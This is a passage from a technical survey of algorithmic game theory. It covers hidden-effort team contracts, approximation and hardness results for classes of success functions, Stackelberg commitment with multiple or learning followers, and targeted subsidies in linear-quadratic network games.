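The planner should hire both agents at 0.9 but only the first at 0.7. If the planner could see effort, it would pay each agent 0.1 for working. At 0.7, it would then earn 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 from the pair and 0.4 from the first agent alone, so it would hire both. When effort is hidden, the first agent can idle and still collect a third of the reward whenever the colleague succeeds alone, which is worth 0.133 on average. To make working at least as attractive as idling, the planner has to pay the agent this amount on top of the 0.1 cost of working, so the agent's expected pay is 0.233.

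The example also shows why the problem is awkward. Adding an agent never lowers f, but it can lower g, even below zero.

### How the difficulty depends on f

With 100 agents, f has about 10³⁰ values, so an algorithm can't read them all and has to use queries instead. A value query returns the success probability of one team. A demand query takes a price for each agent and returns the team with the highest success probability minus its total price. Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, notes that demand queries are more powerful, since a few of them can replace a value query, but a few value queries can't, in general, replace a demand query.

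The table gives the main results. Most of the results in the lower part come from Dütting and colleagues and the papers that followed theirs. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026) added the results for matroids, OXS, gross substitutes and ultra functions.

| Class of f | Meaning | What fast algorithms can do |
|---|---|---|
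| Additive | Each agent adds a fixed amount | FPTAS |
| Weighted matroid rank | Agents have fixed weights, and only the heaviest non-redundant group in the team counts | EPTAS, no FPTAS |
| OXS | The team fills a set of slots, one agent per slot, in the best possible way | Constant ratio, APX-complete |
| Gross substitutes | Raising one agent's price never makes a buyer drop another agent | Constant ratio, no PTAS |
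| Submodular | An agent never adds more to a larger team than to a smaller one within it | Constant ratio, no PTAS |
| XOS | f is the highest of several additive functions | Constant ratio, but only with demand queries |
| Subadditive | Two teams together never do better than the sum of the two apart | Ratio n, none better than about √n |
| Supermodular | An agent never adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one within it | No constant ratio |
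| Ultra | Any member of the smaller of two teams can swap with someone in the other without lowering the sum of their values | No ratio below exponential in n |

An APX-complete problem is APX-hard but has a constant-ratio approximation algorithm. The first five classes, ending with submodular, contain only submodular functions, and gross substitutes are exactly the functions that are both submodular and ultra.

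Even the additive case is NP-hard to solve exactly, by a reduction from Feldman and colleagues' work on matroids. Take a list of numbers that add up to 1, and for each number v create an agent who adds v to the success probability and has a cost of v². This agent's share is v²/v = v, so the planner earns (1 − w)·w from a team whose numbers add up to w. This is at most 1/4, reached only at w = 1/2, so the planner can earn 1/4 if and only if some of the numbers add up to 1/2. Deciding whether they do is NP-hard. An FPTAS still exists because, as in the knapsack problem, an algorithm can round the contributions and record the lowest total of shares for every rounded success probability.

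A matroid is a rule about redundancy, such as "at most two translators per language count". Feldman and colleagues prove that the planner never needs a redundant agent. In a team without redundancy, each agent contributes exactly their own weight, so their share of the reward doesn't depend on their teammates. The algorithm guesses how much of the reward the planner keeps, then looks for the heaviest non-redundant team whose shares fit into the rest. A good algorithm for this search already existed. A few guesses are enough, because either one agent alone is nearly as good as the best team or the planner keeps a sizeable part of the reward. If the rule only sets a quota for each group, as with the translators, the problem even has an FPTAS.

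OXS functions are harder because removing one agent can set off a chain of reassignments among the others. The proof of APX-hardness starts from the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two sides so that as many edges as possible run between them, where every vertex has three edges. For each vertex, the planner hires one of two "state" agents, one for each side, and for each edge, two "detector" agents. A detector contributes 3 units, or only 2 if a state agent could partly fill in for it, which makes its share 50 percent higher. State agents can fill in for both detectors of an edge within a side, but for only one detector of an edge between sides. The cheapest way to hire all the detectors is therefore to put as many edges as possible between the sides.

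For general submodular functions, Dütting and colleagues construct a case where a fifth of the agents are good but hidden among the rest. Any algorithm that gets within a factor of about 1.03 of the optimum has to find a small team with many good agents, which takes exponentially many queries. This result holds whether or not P equals NP, because the obstacle is missing information.

The same is true for ultra functions, where the hidden object is a team T with half of the agents. The success probability depends only on how many agents work, except that it is slightly lower for T than for other teams of its size. It jumps by 1/2 when the number of working agents reaches k, which is one more than half. Suppose each agent's cost is 1/(2k). In an ordinary team of k agents, everyone contributes 1/2 and needs a share of 1/k, so the shares add up to 1 and the planner keeps nothing. But if the team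 is T plus one extra agent, the extra agent contributes slightly more than 1/2 and needs slightly less than 1/k. The planner therefore keeps a small part of the reward, but earns nothing from any other kind of team. With 100 agents there are about 10²⁹ candidates for T, and a value query reveals nothing unless the team queried is T.

### Square-root prices

The constant ratio for submodular functions comes from a pricing method that Dütting and colleagues introduced. Shares are hard to control because each depends on the rest of the team. The method therefore admits only agents whose share is in proportion to their contribution. For some number x on the scale of the best team's success probability, it requires

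c_i/f_i(S) ≤ f_i(S)/x, which is the same as f_i(S) ≥ √(c_i·x).

The right-hand side, √(c_i·x), acts as a price that the agent's contribution has to cover. In Feldman and colleagues' version, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Make a demand query at these prices. Every agent in the resulting team contributes at least their price, since otherwise the team would be better without them.
2. Each share is then at most f_i(S)/x. In a submodular function the marginal contributions add up to at most f(S), so the shares add up to at most f(S)/x.
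3. Dismiss agents one at a time until the success probability is about x/2. Dismissals can only raise the contributions of those who remain, so the bound still holds and the shares add up to at most about 1/2.

The planner now keeps at least half of x/2, which is x/4.

A larger x is better as long as the demand query still returns a team that succeeds with probability at least x/2. Let F be the success probability of the best team and t the sum of its shares. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the prices of that team add up to at most √(t·F·x), so the demand query finds a team that succeeds with probability at least F − √(t·F·x). This is at least x/2 for every x up to (√(t + 2) − √t)²·F. With x at this limit, the ratio between what the best team earns and what the algorithm earns is highest when t = 1/4. Then x = F, the best team earns 3F/4 and the algorithm earns F/4, a ratio of 3.

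That calculation assumes that no single agent matters much. One important agent can make the success probability jump far past x/2 in step 3 or account for most of the best team's value, so the algorithm also tries each agent alone. F and t are also unknown, so the algorithm tries a series of values for x and, for each one, different cutoffs that exclude the agents who would need the largest shares even on their own.

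The original analysis gave a ratio of 258 with value and demand queries. In September 2026, Feldman and colleagues reduced this to 3.287, plus an arbitrarily small error, mainly by accounting for t as well as F. Their method is also quick, needing about 32,000 demand queries for 100 agents and a ratio of 3.387.

With value queries alone, they cut the ratio from 642.7 to 6.128. In this setting, the algorithm must approximate each demand query and dismiss any agents who don't cover their price. For gross substitutes, a greedy procedure can answer demand queries exactly using value queries, so the ratio is 3.287 with either kind of query.

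Two months later, *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 2.311 with value queries alone. The paper is mainly about a planner who knows more than the agents about the project's chances and can decide how much to reveal. If f is submodular whatever the state of the project, telling the agents everything reduces the planner's gain by at most a factor of 4/3. If the agents' work is complementary, telling them everything can reduce a positive gain to zero.

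The 4/3 and 2.311 results both rely on a rule for dismissing agents. Suppose the planner set aside a share s for an agent expected to contribute d, but the agent actually contributes only r·d, where r is a fraction. The agent now needs a share of s/r. If the planner keeps the agent with probability r, the expected payment is still s, and the expected loss in success probability is (1 − r)·r·d, which is at most d/4. Instead of choosing at random, the algorithm calculates whether keeping or dismissing the agent is better. It alternates between dismissing agents and greedily refilling the team.

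The ratio of 2.311 is a theoretical result for now. Even at the coarsest accuracy in the proof, the algorithm starts by trying every set of up to roughly 10⁵³ agents who need more than a tiny share. Any real team is far smaller than that, so the size limit excludes no sets and the algorithm has to try every one.

### One contract for every equilibrium

The lowest possible shares leave every team member indifferent between working and idling, so they may end up in a different equilibrium. In the example where the pair succeeds with probability 0.9, shares of 0.2 and 0.25 also allow an equilibrium in which nobody works.

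A tiny extra share fixes this if f is submodular, every agent has a positive cost, and each agent only decides whether to work. An agent's work adds least to f when everyone else is working. With the extra share, the agent strictly prefers to work even then, and so works whatever the others do.

When agents' efforts are complementary, no bonus can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody works. Suppose a project worth 1 succeeds with probability 0.8 if two agents both work, and never otherwise. If working costs each agent 0.1, a 1/8 share of the reward is enough for each to work when the other does, and the planner expects to earn 0.6. But an agent who works alone achieves nothing, so under every contract there is also an equilibrium in which both agents idle and the planner earns nothing.

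The simple fix can also fail for submodular functions when agents choose among several tasks, because a colleague's absence may tempt an agent to switch to another task. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, found a fix that covers this case and a much wider notion of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over the agents' joint behaviour in which no agent would do better on average by switching to one fixed choice. It includes every Nash equilibrium, and the behaviour of agents who learn with no-regret algorithms approaches this kind of equilibrium over time.

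The planner can fix this by multiplying all the shares by some factor γ above 1 and adding a tiny amount to each. Every coarse correlated equilibrium under the new contract then has an expected reward of at least ½·(1 − 1/γ) times that of the original equilibrium. Doubling the shares, for example, guarantees at least a quarter of the original reward. The proof adds up, over all agents, the condition that no agent can gain by returning to what they did in the original equilibrium. The planner can afford to double the shares only if they originally add up to less than half of the reward, so it may have to choose a smaller team first.

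A planner might also hope to gain from equilibria in which agents act at random or coordinate. Dütting and colleagues prove that for submodular and XOS functions, this can help by at most a constant factor, which is 112 in their proof. For every contract and every coarse correlated equilibrium, some other contract has an ordinary equilibrium without randomness that is nearly as good in this sense. They find it with the help of a potential,

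f(S) − Σ c_i/α_i,

where the sum runs over the agents who work. When agent i starts to work, the potential changes by f_i − c_i/α_i, which is the agent's own gain divided by α_i. A team that maximizes the potential is therefore an equilibrium, much as drivers settle where Beckmann's potential is lowest.

Together, these results give a fast algorithm for submodular functions. It finds a single contract under which every coarse correlated equilibrium is within a constant factor of the best one under any contract. The algorithm needs only value queries if agents just choose whether to work, but it also needs demand queries if they have several tasks.

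XOS functions have no such guarantee, since for some of them every contract has an equilibrium far worse than the best equilibrium of the best contract. With subadditive functions, even the optimistic comparison fails, because randomness can raise the planner's gain by a factor of about √n.

The example behind that factor has 2n agents with a cost of 2/(3n) each, plus two helpers who work for free. The reward can exceed 1 here. When everybody works, half of the 2n agents contribute 1 each and the other half contribute 2 each, and the helpers' behaviour determines which half is which. The agents' shares then add up to 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, which leaves nothing for the planner. If each helper flips a coin, every agent contributes 1.5 on average, and the shares add up to only 8/9. The planner keeps a ninth of a reward that grows like √n, whereas no equilibrium without randomness earns the planner more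 than 6.5.

### Budgets and agents with several tasks

Many planners can't give away as much of the reward as they like. For example, a start-up may have to reserve part of its equity for investors. Suppose the agents' shares may add up to at most B. For submodular functions, a constant ratio is still possible under this cap if agents only choose whether to work. It is also possible when agents have several tasks but there is no cap. *One Action Too Many* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) proves that with both a cap and several tasks, no fast algorithm has any finite ratio for submodular functions, even with demand queries. This holds even if only one agent has one extra task.

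The methods for submodular functions rely on the fact that dismissing an agent only makes the others more willing to work. With several tasks this can fail. Suppose a programmer can do a quick job at a cost of 0.05, a thorough job at a cost of 0.1, or both. The success probabilities depend on whether a tester also works:

| Programmer's work | Without the tester | With the tester |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1 |
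| Quick job | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Thorough job | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

This function is submodular. Without the tester, the programmer needs half of the reward to make a thorough job worthwhile. The tester adds 0.1 to a thorough job but nothing to a quick one, so with the tester, the programmer needs only a quarter of the reward. If the tester's cost is 0.005, the tester needs a share of 0.005/0.1 = 0.05. Hiring the tester therefore cuts the total payout from 0.5 to 0.3. If the payout is capped at 0.4, the planner can afford a thorough job only by hiring the tester.

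In Feldman and colleagues' proof, one special agent has the programmer's role, and the project is nearly worthless unless this agent does the good task. Under the cap, the planner can afford to pay for the good task only if one particular half of the remaining agents also work. Finding that half takes exponentially many queries, and a planner who doesn't find it gets almost nothing.

For gross-substitutes functions, dismissing colleagues never makes an agent drop a task, even an agent who has several. A fast algorithm can therefore get within a constant factor of the optimum under any cap, and for additive functions there is an FPTAS. The programmer's table is not a gross-substitutes function.

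A limit on the team itself is easier to handle when agents only choose whether to work. *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (Doron-Arad, Shachnai and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent a size, such as the office space they need, and limits the team's total size. For additive rewards, it provides an FPTAS with one such limit and a PTAS with several, and the selected team is always an exact equilibrium.

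## Committing first when several players respond

In a toll problem, drivers jointly minimize a potential, and in a contract problem, a simple formula gives the lowest share that makes a team member work. A general finite game has no such helpful structure, only a table of what each player earns for every combination of actions. The leader commits to a mixed strategy, which gives each of its actions a probability. The followers learn these probabilities and then choose their own actions.

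A fast algorithm can find the leader's best commitment when there is one follower, but when two followers respond by playing a Nash equilibrium, no fast algorithm can guarantee the leader a payoff within even a polynomial factor, in the size of the game, of the best possible, unless P = NP.

### One follower

Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, use the following game, where the leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

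| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays U, which earns it 1 more than D whatever the follower does. The follower then plays L, and the leader earns 1. If the leader instead commits to D, the follower switches to R, and the leader earns 2.

A mixed strategy does better still. Let p be the probability of U, so that the follower expects p from L and 1 − p from R. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed taking the follower's actions one at a time and finding the best commitment that makes each of them a best reply:

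- For L, p must be at least 1/2. The leader earns p, which is at most 1.
- For R, p must be at most 1/2. The leader earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which is at most 2.5.

The leader therefore plays U and D with equal probability and earns 2.5, if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. In a larger game, each case is a linear program in the leader's probabilities. A single follower never needs to randomize, so a game with 50 follower actions requires only 50 linear programs. Airport police in Los Angeles have used such methods to randomize their checkpoints, and the US air marshals have used them to choose flights.

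### Two followers

Two followers may have no equilibrium unless they randomize, for example when one wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ. The leader then can't just list the possible replies. Each follower's expected payoff also multiplies two unknowns, the leader's probabilities and the other follower's, so the constraints are no longer linear. The leader could guess which actions each follower uses, but with two followers and 10 actions each there are about a million guesses, and the constraints still contain these products after each one.

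*Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* (Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti, 2017) solves small games exactly under the optimistic assumption. One of its formulations uses binary variables and a large constant M to require that each follower action be either unused or a best reply. M is easy to choose, since it can be the difference between a follower's highest and lowest payoffs. The main difficulty is the products of the players' action probabilities. For three players, the solvers found exact solutions with up to 9 actions per player. With about 40 actions each, they found solutions with a proven optimality gap of up to 35 percent.

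The same group, Basilico, Coniglio and colleagues, proved how hard the problem is in general in *Bilevel programming methods for computing single-leader-multi-follower equilibria*. Their proof starts from a known translation of a logical formula into a game between two followers with m actions each. In the obvious equilibrium, both followers play their last action and earn almost nothing. Another equilibrium, in which each follower earns m, exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

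We now add a leader who has only one action. The leader receives 1/2^m from each follower who plays the last action and 1 from each follower who doesn't. An optimistic leader therefore earns 2 if the formula can be satisfied and 2/2^m if it can't. With 20 actions, these values differ by a factor of about a million. An algorithm with any polynomial approximation ratio could tell the two cases apart once m is large enough, and so could decide whether any given formula can be satisfied.

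Swapping the leader's two payoffs proves the same result for the pessimistic version. The leader then does well in the obvious equilibrium and badly in the other, so its worst case is bad exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

Since this leader has no choice to make, all the hardness comes from the followers' side. One equilibrium of the formula game is obvious, and the hard part is determining whether there is another that is better or worse for the leader. This is a different difficulty from that of finding some equilibrium in a general game, which is PPAD-complete even for two players, meaning that a solution always exists but a fast method for finding one is unlikely.

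### When followers don't randomize

If the followers play only pure strategies, each picking a single action, the optimistic version becomes easy. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2019), in *Computing a Pessimistic Stackelberg Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, point out that the leader can solve one linear program for each combination of follower actions. Two followers with 10 actions each require 100 programs. The number of programs grows exponentially with the number of followers, but the payoff table does too, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the input.

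This argument fails when the game has a shorter description. In a polymatrix game, each pair of players has its own small payoff table, and a player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from its pairs. Twenty players with two actions each have 190 tables but more than a million combinations of actions. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (De Nittis, 2018) shows that computing the best commitment in general polymatrix games is hard even when everyone plays pure strategies.

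The pessimistic version is NP-hard even with the full table and two followers. Coniglio and colleagues prove this with the independent set problem, which asks for the largest group of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. The leader has one action per vertex. The followers' payoffs are such that their only possible equilibria are for both to name the same vertex v, and this is an equilibrium exactly when the leader plays v with at least some small probability c. If both followers name v, the leader earns

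- 0 if it plays v itself,
- 1 if it plays a vertex with no edge to v,
- a large negative amount if it plays a neighbour of v.

The task is easy for an optimistic leader, which plays some vertex v with probability c and a vertex w that isn't a neighbour of v the rest of the time. It earns 1 − c if the followers name v, as it hopes, but only c if they name w. A pessimistic leader has to do well in every equilibrium, so it must spread its probability evenly over an independent set, which is a group of vertices with no edges between them. With J vertices in the set, it earns 1 − 1/J whichever one the followers name. The most that a pessimistic leader can guarantee itself therefore determines the size of the largest independent set.

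Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for the pessimistic version with three followers achieves a polynomial approximation ratio. When all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, none can guarantee even a result within 0.99 of the optimum. The optimistic and pessimistic versions are very different problems with three followers, whereas with one follower both can be solved in polynomial time.

### Games where the structure helps

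In a congestion game, pure equilibria always exist, and players reach one if they keep switching to better options one at a time. Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues (2018), in *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games*, study the case where each player uses one resource, such as one machine in a shared laboratory. The leader is one of the users and wants to minimize its own cost, not the total cost. The results are the same for optimistic and pessimistic leaders:

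| Available resources | Cost as more players use a resource | Leader commits to one resource | Leader may randomize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | Rises | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Same for everyone | May rise or fall | Polynomial | No polynomial ratio |
| Differ between players | Either | No polynomial ratio | No polynomial ratio |

In the first row, randomizing never lowers the leader's cost, so a greedy algorithm that tries the leader's available resources one at a time is enough. In the last row, the problem is hard even if the leader has only one available resource. The leader then has nothing to decide, as in the formula game, and the difficulty is determining which equilibria the followers could reach.

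The problem is also easy when many followers respond to the leader but not to one another. Suppose the leader has two actions and plays the first with probability p. Each of 20 followers also has two actions, and switches between them at most once as p goes from 0 to 1. The 20 switching points divide the range into at most 21 intervals, and the leader solves one linear program for each, even though the followers' actions have over a million combinations.

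Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*. For a fixed number of leader actions, the number of such regions grows only polynomially with the number of followers, even if each follower has one of several private types. A leader that doesn't know how common each type is can learn this over repeated rounds. If it sees the followers' types after each round, its total loss from not knowing these frequencies in advance barely depends on the number of followers.

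### Sending recommendations

The leader can also make the general problem tractable by recommending actions to the followers. It draws an action for every player from a commonly known joint distribution, plays its own, and privately tells each follower theirs. Followers can ignore the advice, so accepting it must be in each follower's own interest.

Let p(a, s) be the probability that a given follower's recommended action is a and that the other players, including the leader, are to play the combination s. Let u(a, s) be this follower's payoff. Obeying a is at least as good as playing b instead if

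Σ p(a, s)·u(b, s) ≤ Σ p(a, s)·u(a, s),

where the sums run over all combinations s. The payoffs are known numbers and the probabilities p are the only unknowns, so this is a linear constraint. Conitzer and Korzhyk's linear program maximizes the leader's expected payoff under one such constraint for every follower and every pair of actions a and b. A game with three players and 40 actions each has 64,000 unknown probabilities and 3,120 of these constraints, which is routine for a modern solver.

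The program is a relaxation of the optimistic Nash version. Any Nash equilibrium the followers could play in response to the leader's mixed strategy satisfies the constraints, because each follower is playing a best reply. The optimum is therefore an upper bound on what the leader could earn without recommendations. If the leader has a way to send the recommendations, it can carry out the solution without rounding it.

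Conitzer and Korzhyk illustrate this with a game between the manager of a wildlife refuge, a lion and a photographer. The refuge has two open places, A and B. The lion can also hide, and the photographer can stay at home.

| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Manager (leader) | 2 for being in the same place as the lion, 1 if the lion is in the other open place, 0 if it hides |
| Lion | 1 if it is alone, 0 if it meets anybody |
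| Photographer | 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home, 0 for going out and missing it |

Suppose first that the manager can't send recommendations. If it randomizes between A and B, the lion hides because both places are risky, and the manager earns 0. If the manager always goes to A, the lion may go to B, but at most half the time. If it went more often, the photographer would go to B too, and the lion would be better off hiding. The manager therefore earns at most 1/2.

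With recommendations, the manager tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, sends the lion to the other place, and always tells the photographer to stay at home. The lion is alone and earns 1, its highest possible payoff. The photographer knows that the lion is outdoors but not where, so going out would earn 2 · 1/2 = 1 on average, no more than staying at home. The manager now earns 1 every time, twice as much as before. This is the most it can achieve, because the lion would never agree to a plan in which it sometimes meets the manager.

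The manager's commitment depends on three conditions that leaders often can't meet. The manager must reach each follower privately, since a photographer who overheard the lion's instructions would go straight to the lion. It must also keep its word after the coin toss, even when it could earn 2 by following the lion. And the followers must know the true probabilities. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, notes that the usual justification for commitment in security games is that an attacker can watch the defender repeatedly and learn its habits. If nobody can observe the leader, a model in which everyone chooses at once is more natural.

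Recommendations also don't remove the need for optimism. The lion earns 1 by hiding, whatever the others do, so it is indifferent between obeying and staying hidden. The manager can't change that with recommendations alone, but could with payments. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) let the leader also promise payments that depend on the outcome. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in some versions of their problem, but a fast algorithm exists for any number of players if the leader can also send signals.

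### Followers who might not cooperate

Even with one follower, the leader's payoff can depend on how the follower breaks ties. In the first game of this section, the follower is indifferent between L and R when the leader plays U and D with equal probability. If the follower picks L, the leader earns 0.5 instead of 2.5.

*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that this is typical. If the payoffs of a game with one follower are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader has a unique best commitment under the optimistic assumption. This commitment is either a single action, to which the follower has only one best reply, or a mixed strategy, to which the follower has another best reply that is worse for the leader.

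This is because the leader's payoff is linear in the leader's probabilities as long as the follower's reply stays the same, so the payoff is highest at a corner of the region where that reply is best for the follower. Unless that corner is a single action, it lies on the border with another region, where the follower is indifferent. The leader's loss from the wrong reply is also unlikely to be small. If the leader's payoffs are drawn from −W to W, the chance that the best commitment is mixed and the loss is Δ or less is at most roughly proportional to Δ/W.

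An earlier, more reassuring result by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir is that in almost all games with one follower, a pessimistic leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic value. In the example, the leader can play U with probability 0.49, which makes R strictly better for the follower and earns the leader 2.49. But the follower now loses only 0.02 by playing L, so a slightly careless follower could still lower the leader's payoff by 2. Reducing the probability to 0.4 raises the follower's loss from playing L to 0.2 and lowers the leader's payoff to 2.4. The leader gives up δ/2 to protect itself against followers who tolerate a loss of just under δ.

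With several followers, a small adjustment to the leader's strategy can eliminate the equilibrium that is best for the leader. Coniglio and colleagues give a game with two followers in which the leader plays its second action with probability ρ. With one of their parameters set to 100, the game has an equilibrium for every ρ in which each follower earns 1 and the leader's payoff rises from 0.0002 at ρ = 0 to 0.04 at ρ = 1. In a second equilibrium, which exists only at ρ = 0, the followers earn nothing and the leader earns 1. The optimistic value is therefore 1, but the best the leader can guarantee is 0.04. The optimistic assumption is also implausible here, since both followers strongly prefer the first equilibrium.

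A planner who pays a team can sometimes rule out bad equilibria by paying slightly higher shares, but a leader in a general game cannot do this and may have to plan for the worst equilibrium. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue that this leader should also consider approximate equilibria, in which no follower can gain more than ε by deviating. The set of exact equilibria can change abruptly with the leader's choice, so a tiny numerical error in a computed plan might lead to a very different outcome.

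Another game by Coniglio and colleagues shows the effect. The leader again picks a probability ρ. It earns 5 + 5ρ in the good equilibrium, but once ρ reaches 1/2 there is also a bad equilibrium, in which it earns 1. A pessimistic leader wants ρ as close to 1/2 as possible without reaching it, so no choice is best. If the leader allows for deviations worth up to ε = 0.1, the bad outcome becomes possible at ρ = 0.4. The leader then stays just below 0.4 and secures almost 7, compared with a limit of 7.5 for exact equilibria.

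Li and colleagues study games in continuous time with random disturbances. They replace the equilibrium constraint with an imaginary opponent who chooses the followers' behaviour to hurt the leader, but is penalised for choosing behaviour far from an equilibrium. As the penalty grows, the value of this game approaches what the leader can guarantee when ε shrinks to zero. This gives a differential equation over probability distributions that describes the leader's value, but it doesn't give a fast algorithm.

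### Followers who learn

Followers may not play an equilibrium. A follower who meets the leader many times might instead use a learning rule such as multiplicative weights. Under this rule, the follower chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(η·S), where S is the total payoff the action would have earned so far and η sets the speed of learning. If the leader knows the rule, it can predict every response, so indifference and multiple equilibria are no longer a problem.

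A leader can often exploit such a follower. Consider this game:

| | Follower plays X | Follower plays Y | Follower plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 0, 0.1 | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Leader plays D | 0, −1 | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |

No mixed commitment earns the leader more than 0. The leader wants to play D against Y, but Y is a best reply only if the leader plays U at least half the time, and then the leader's average payoff against Y is at most 0.

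Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the follower always picks the action with the highest total so far. (Over a long game, multiplicative weights lead to nearly the same behaviour.) The leader plays U for 500 rounds. The follower plays X, whose total rises to 50, while Z's total falls to −500. Then the leader switches to D. After 50 rounds, X has lost its lead and the follower switches to Y. Z needs another 450 rounds to catch up, and the leader earns 2 in each of them. The leader's total for the game is about 900, or 0.9 per round. The follower ends with a total of 0, and no fixed action would have earned it more, so it has no regret.

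Finding the leader's best sequence of actions is hard in general. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within c·T of the highest possible total over T rounds, for some positive constant c. The worst-case loss per round therefore doesn't vanish as the game gets longer. The proof uses the travelling salesman problem with all distances equal to 1 or 2. The leader's actions are the roads between cities, and a good sequence of actions yields a short tour. The difficulty comes from choosing the order of the leader's actions, even with only one follower whose behaviour is fully predictable.

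Their proof covers multiplicative weights and a leader who plays a single action in each round. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends it to every deterministic "mean-based" rule with a small enough threshold. A mean-based rule rarely plays an action whose total is behind another's by more than the threshold. The paper also shows that a leader who can randomize in every round still can't reliably get close to the best sequence of single actions.

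The proof again uses the independent set problem. The leader must spend rounds "activating" a vertex before it can "harvest" a reward from it, as the leader above did with U and D. If it activates two vertices joined by an edge, the follower prefers other actions that limit the reward. The leader's total reward therefore depends on how large an independent set it finds. It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with a large independent set from graphs whose largest independent set is 128 times smaller.

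Some cases are easy. Assos and colleagues list fast algorithms by other researchers for games where each player has two actions and for followers with a short memory. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis add that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the leader can play a best reply to the follower's current probabilities in every round. This earns at least the value of the game, which is the amount per round that the leader can secure against any opponent. Over all rounds, no sequence of leader actions can earn more than this value plus the follower's total regret. Against a no-regret learner, the leader's average shortfall from the best sequence therefore shrinks to zero.

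## Subsidising people who influence one another in a network

A school that wants its pupils to work harder can pay for tutoring. Pupils with a tutor study more, which makes studying more worthwhile for their friends, and the friends' extra effort encourages the tutored pupils to study even more. As the planner, the school has to decide which pupils to support and how much tutoring to pay for each.

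This network game has only one equilibrium, given by a formula, whereas in general games with several followers the leader can't quickly tell which equilibria are possible. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2020) uses the formula to find the best subsidies.

Each person i chooses an effort x_i and receives

x_i · (θ_i + b · Σ g_ij·x_j) − x_i²/2.

Here θ_i is the person's private incentive, g_ij is the strength of the link between i and j, and b measures how strongly people respond to their neighbours. The sum runs over everybody else. This is called a linear-quadratic game, because the best effort is linear: it equals the bracket, θ_i + b · Σ g_ij·x_j. If G is the table of link strengths, an equilibrium satisfies x = θ + bGx, so

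x = (I − bG)^(−1) θ,

where I is the identity matrix. Since each person's effort equals the bracket, each person's payoff is x_i²/2.

Let h be the incentives people start with and y the planner's changes to them. The planner's problem is:

choose y to maximize ½ Σ x_i², where x = (I − bG)^(−1) (h + y) and Σ y_i² ≤ C.

Because the budget C limits the sum of squares, doubling one person's subsidy costs four times as much.

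### Two friends

Suppose two people share a link of strength 1 and b = 0.5. Their equilibrium efforts are

x₁ = (4θ₁ + 2θ₂)/3 and x₂ = (2θ₁ + 4θ₂)/3.

If the planner raises both incentives by 1, each effort rises by 2, because each person's extra effort encourages the other. If the planner raises one incentive by 1 and lowers the other by 1, each effort changes by only 2/3, because each person's change works against the other's. Both plans use 2 units of the budget, and without the network both would change each effort by 1.

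Even a planner who cares about only one of the two people should support both. In an example from *Interventions in Network Games with Community Structure* (Jin and Liu, 2021), each person has their own planner and starts with an incentive of 1. The first planner has a budget of 25 and the second has nothing. If the first planner spends everything on its own person, that person's effort is 8.67. If it gives 9 of the 25 to the other planner, the subsidies are 4 and 3, and its own person's effort rises to 9.33.

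### Ranking subsidies by eigenvectors

"Both up" and "one up, one down" are the eigenvectors of this two-person network. An eigenvector of G is a pattern of changes that G only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue λ. The eigenvalues here are 1 and −1. If the planner changes incentives in such a pattern, efforts change in the same pattern, multiplied by

1 + bλ + (bλ)² + ... = 1/(1 − bλ).

Each term is one more round of influence. For three people in a line, again with b = 0.5, the patterns are:

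| First end, middle, other end | Eigenvalue | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.41, 1 | 1.41 | 3.41 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1.41, 1 | −1.41 | 0.59 |

The top pattern spends half the budget on the person in the middle, who influences both of the others.

A symmetric network of n people has n such patterns at right angles to one another, and any plan is a mixture of them. Let h_k and y_k be the amounts of pattern k in h and y, and let α_k be the square of its multiplier. The planner's problem then becomes

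maximize ½ Σ α_k · (h_k + y_k)², where Σ y_k² ≤ C.

The patterns no longer affect one another, except that they share a budget. Galeotti and colleagues' solution is

y_k = h_k · α_k/(m − α_k),

where m is a number larger than every α_k. A smaller m means more spending, so the planner only has to lower m until the plan uses up the budget. The two-level program has turned into a search for one number.

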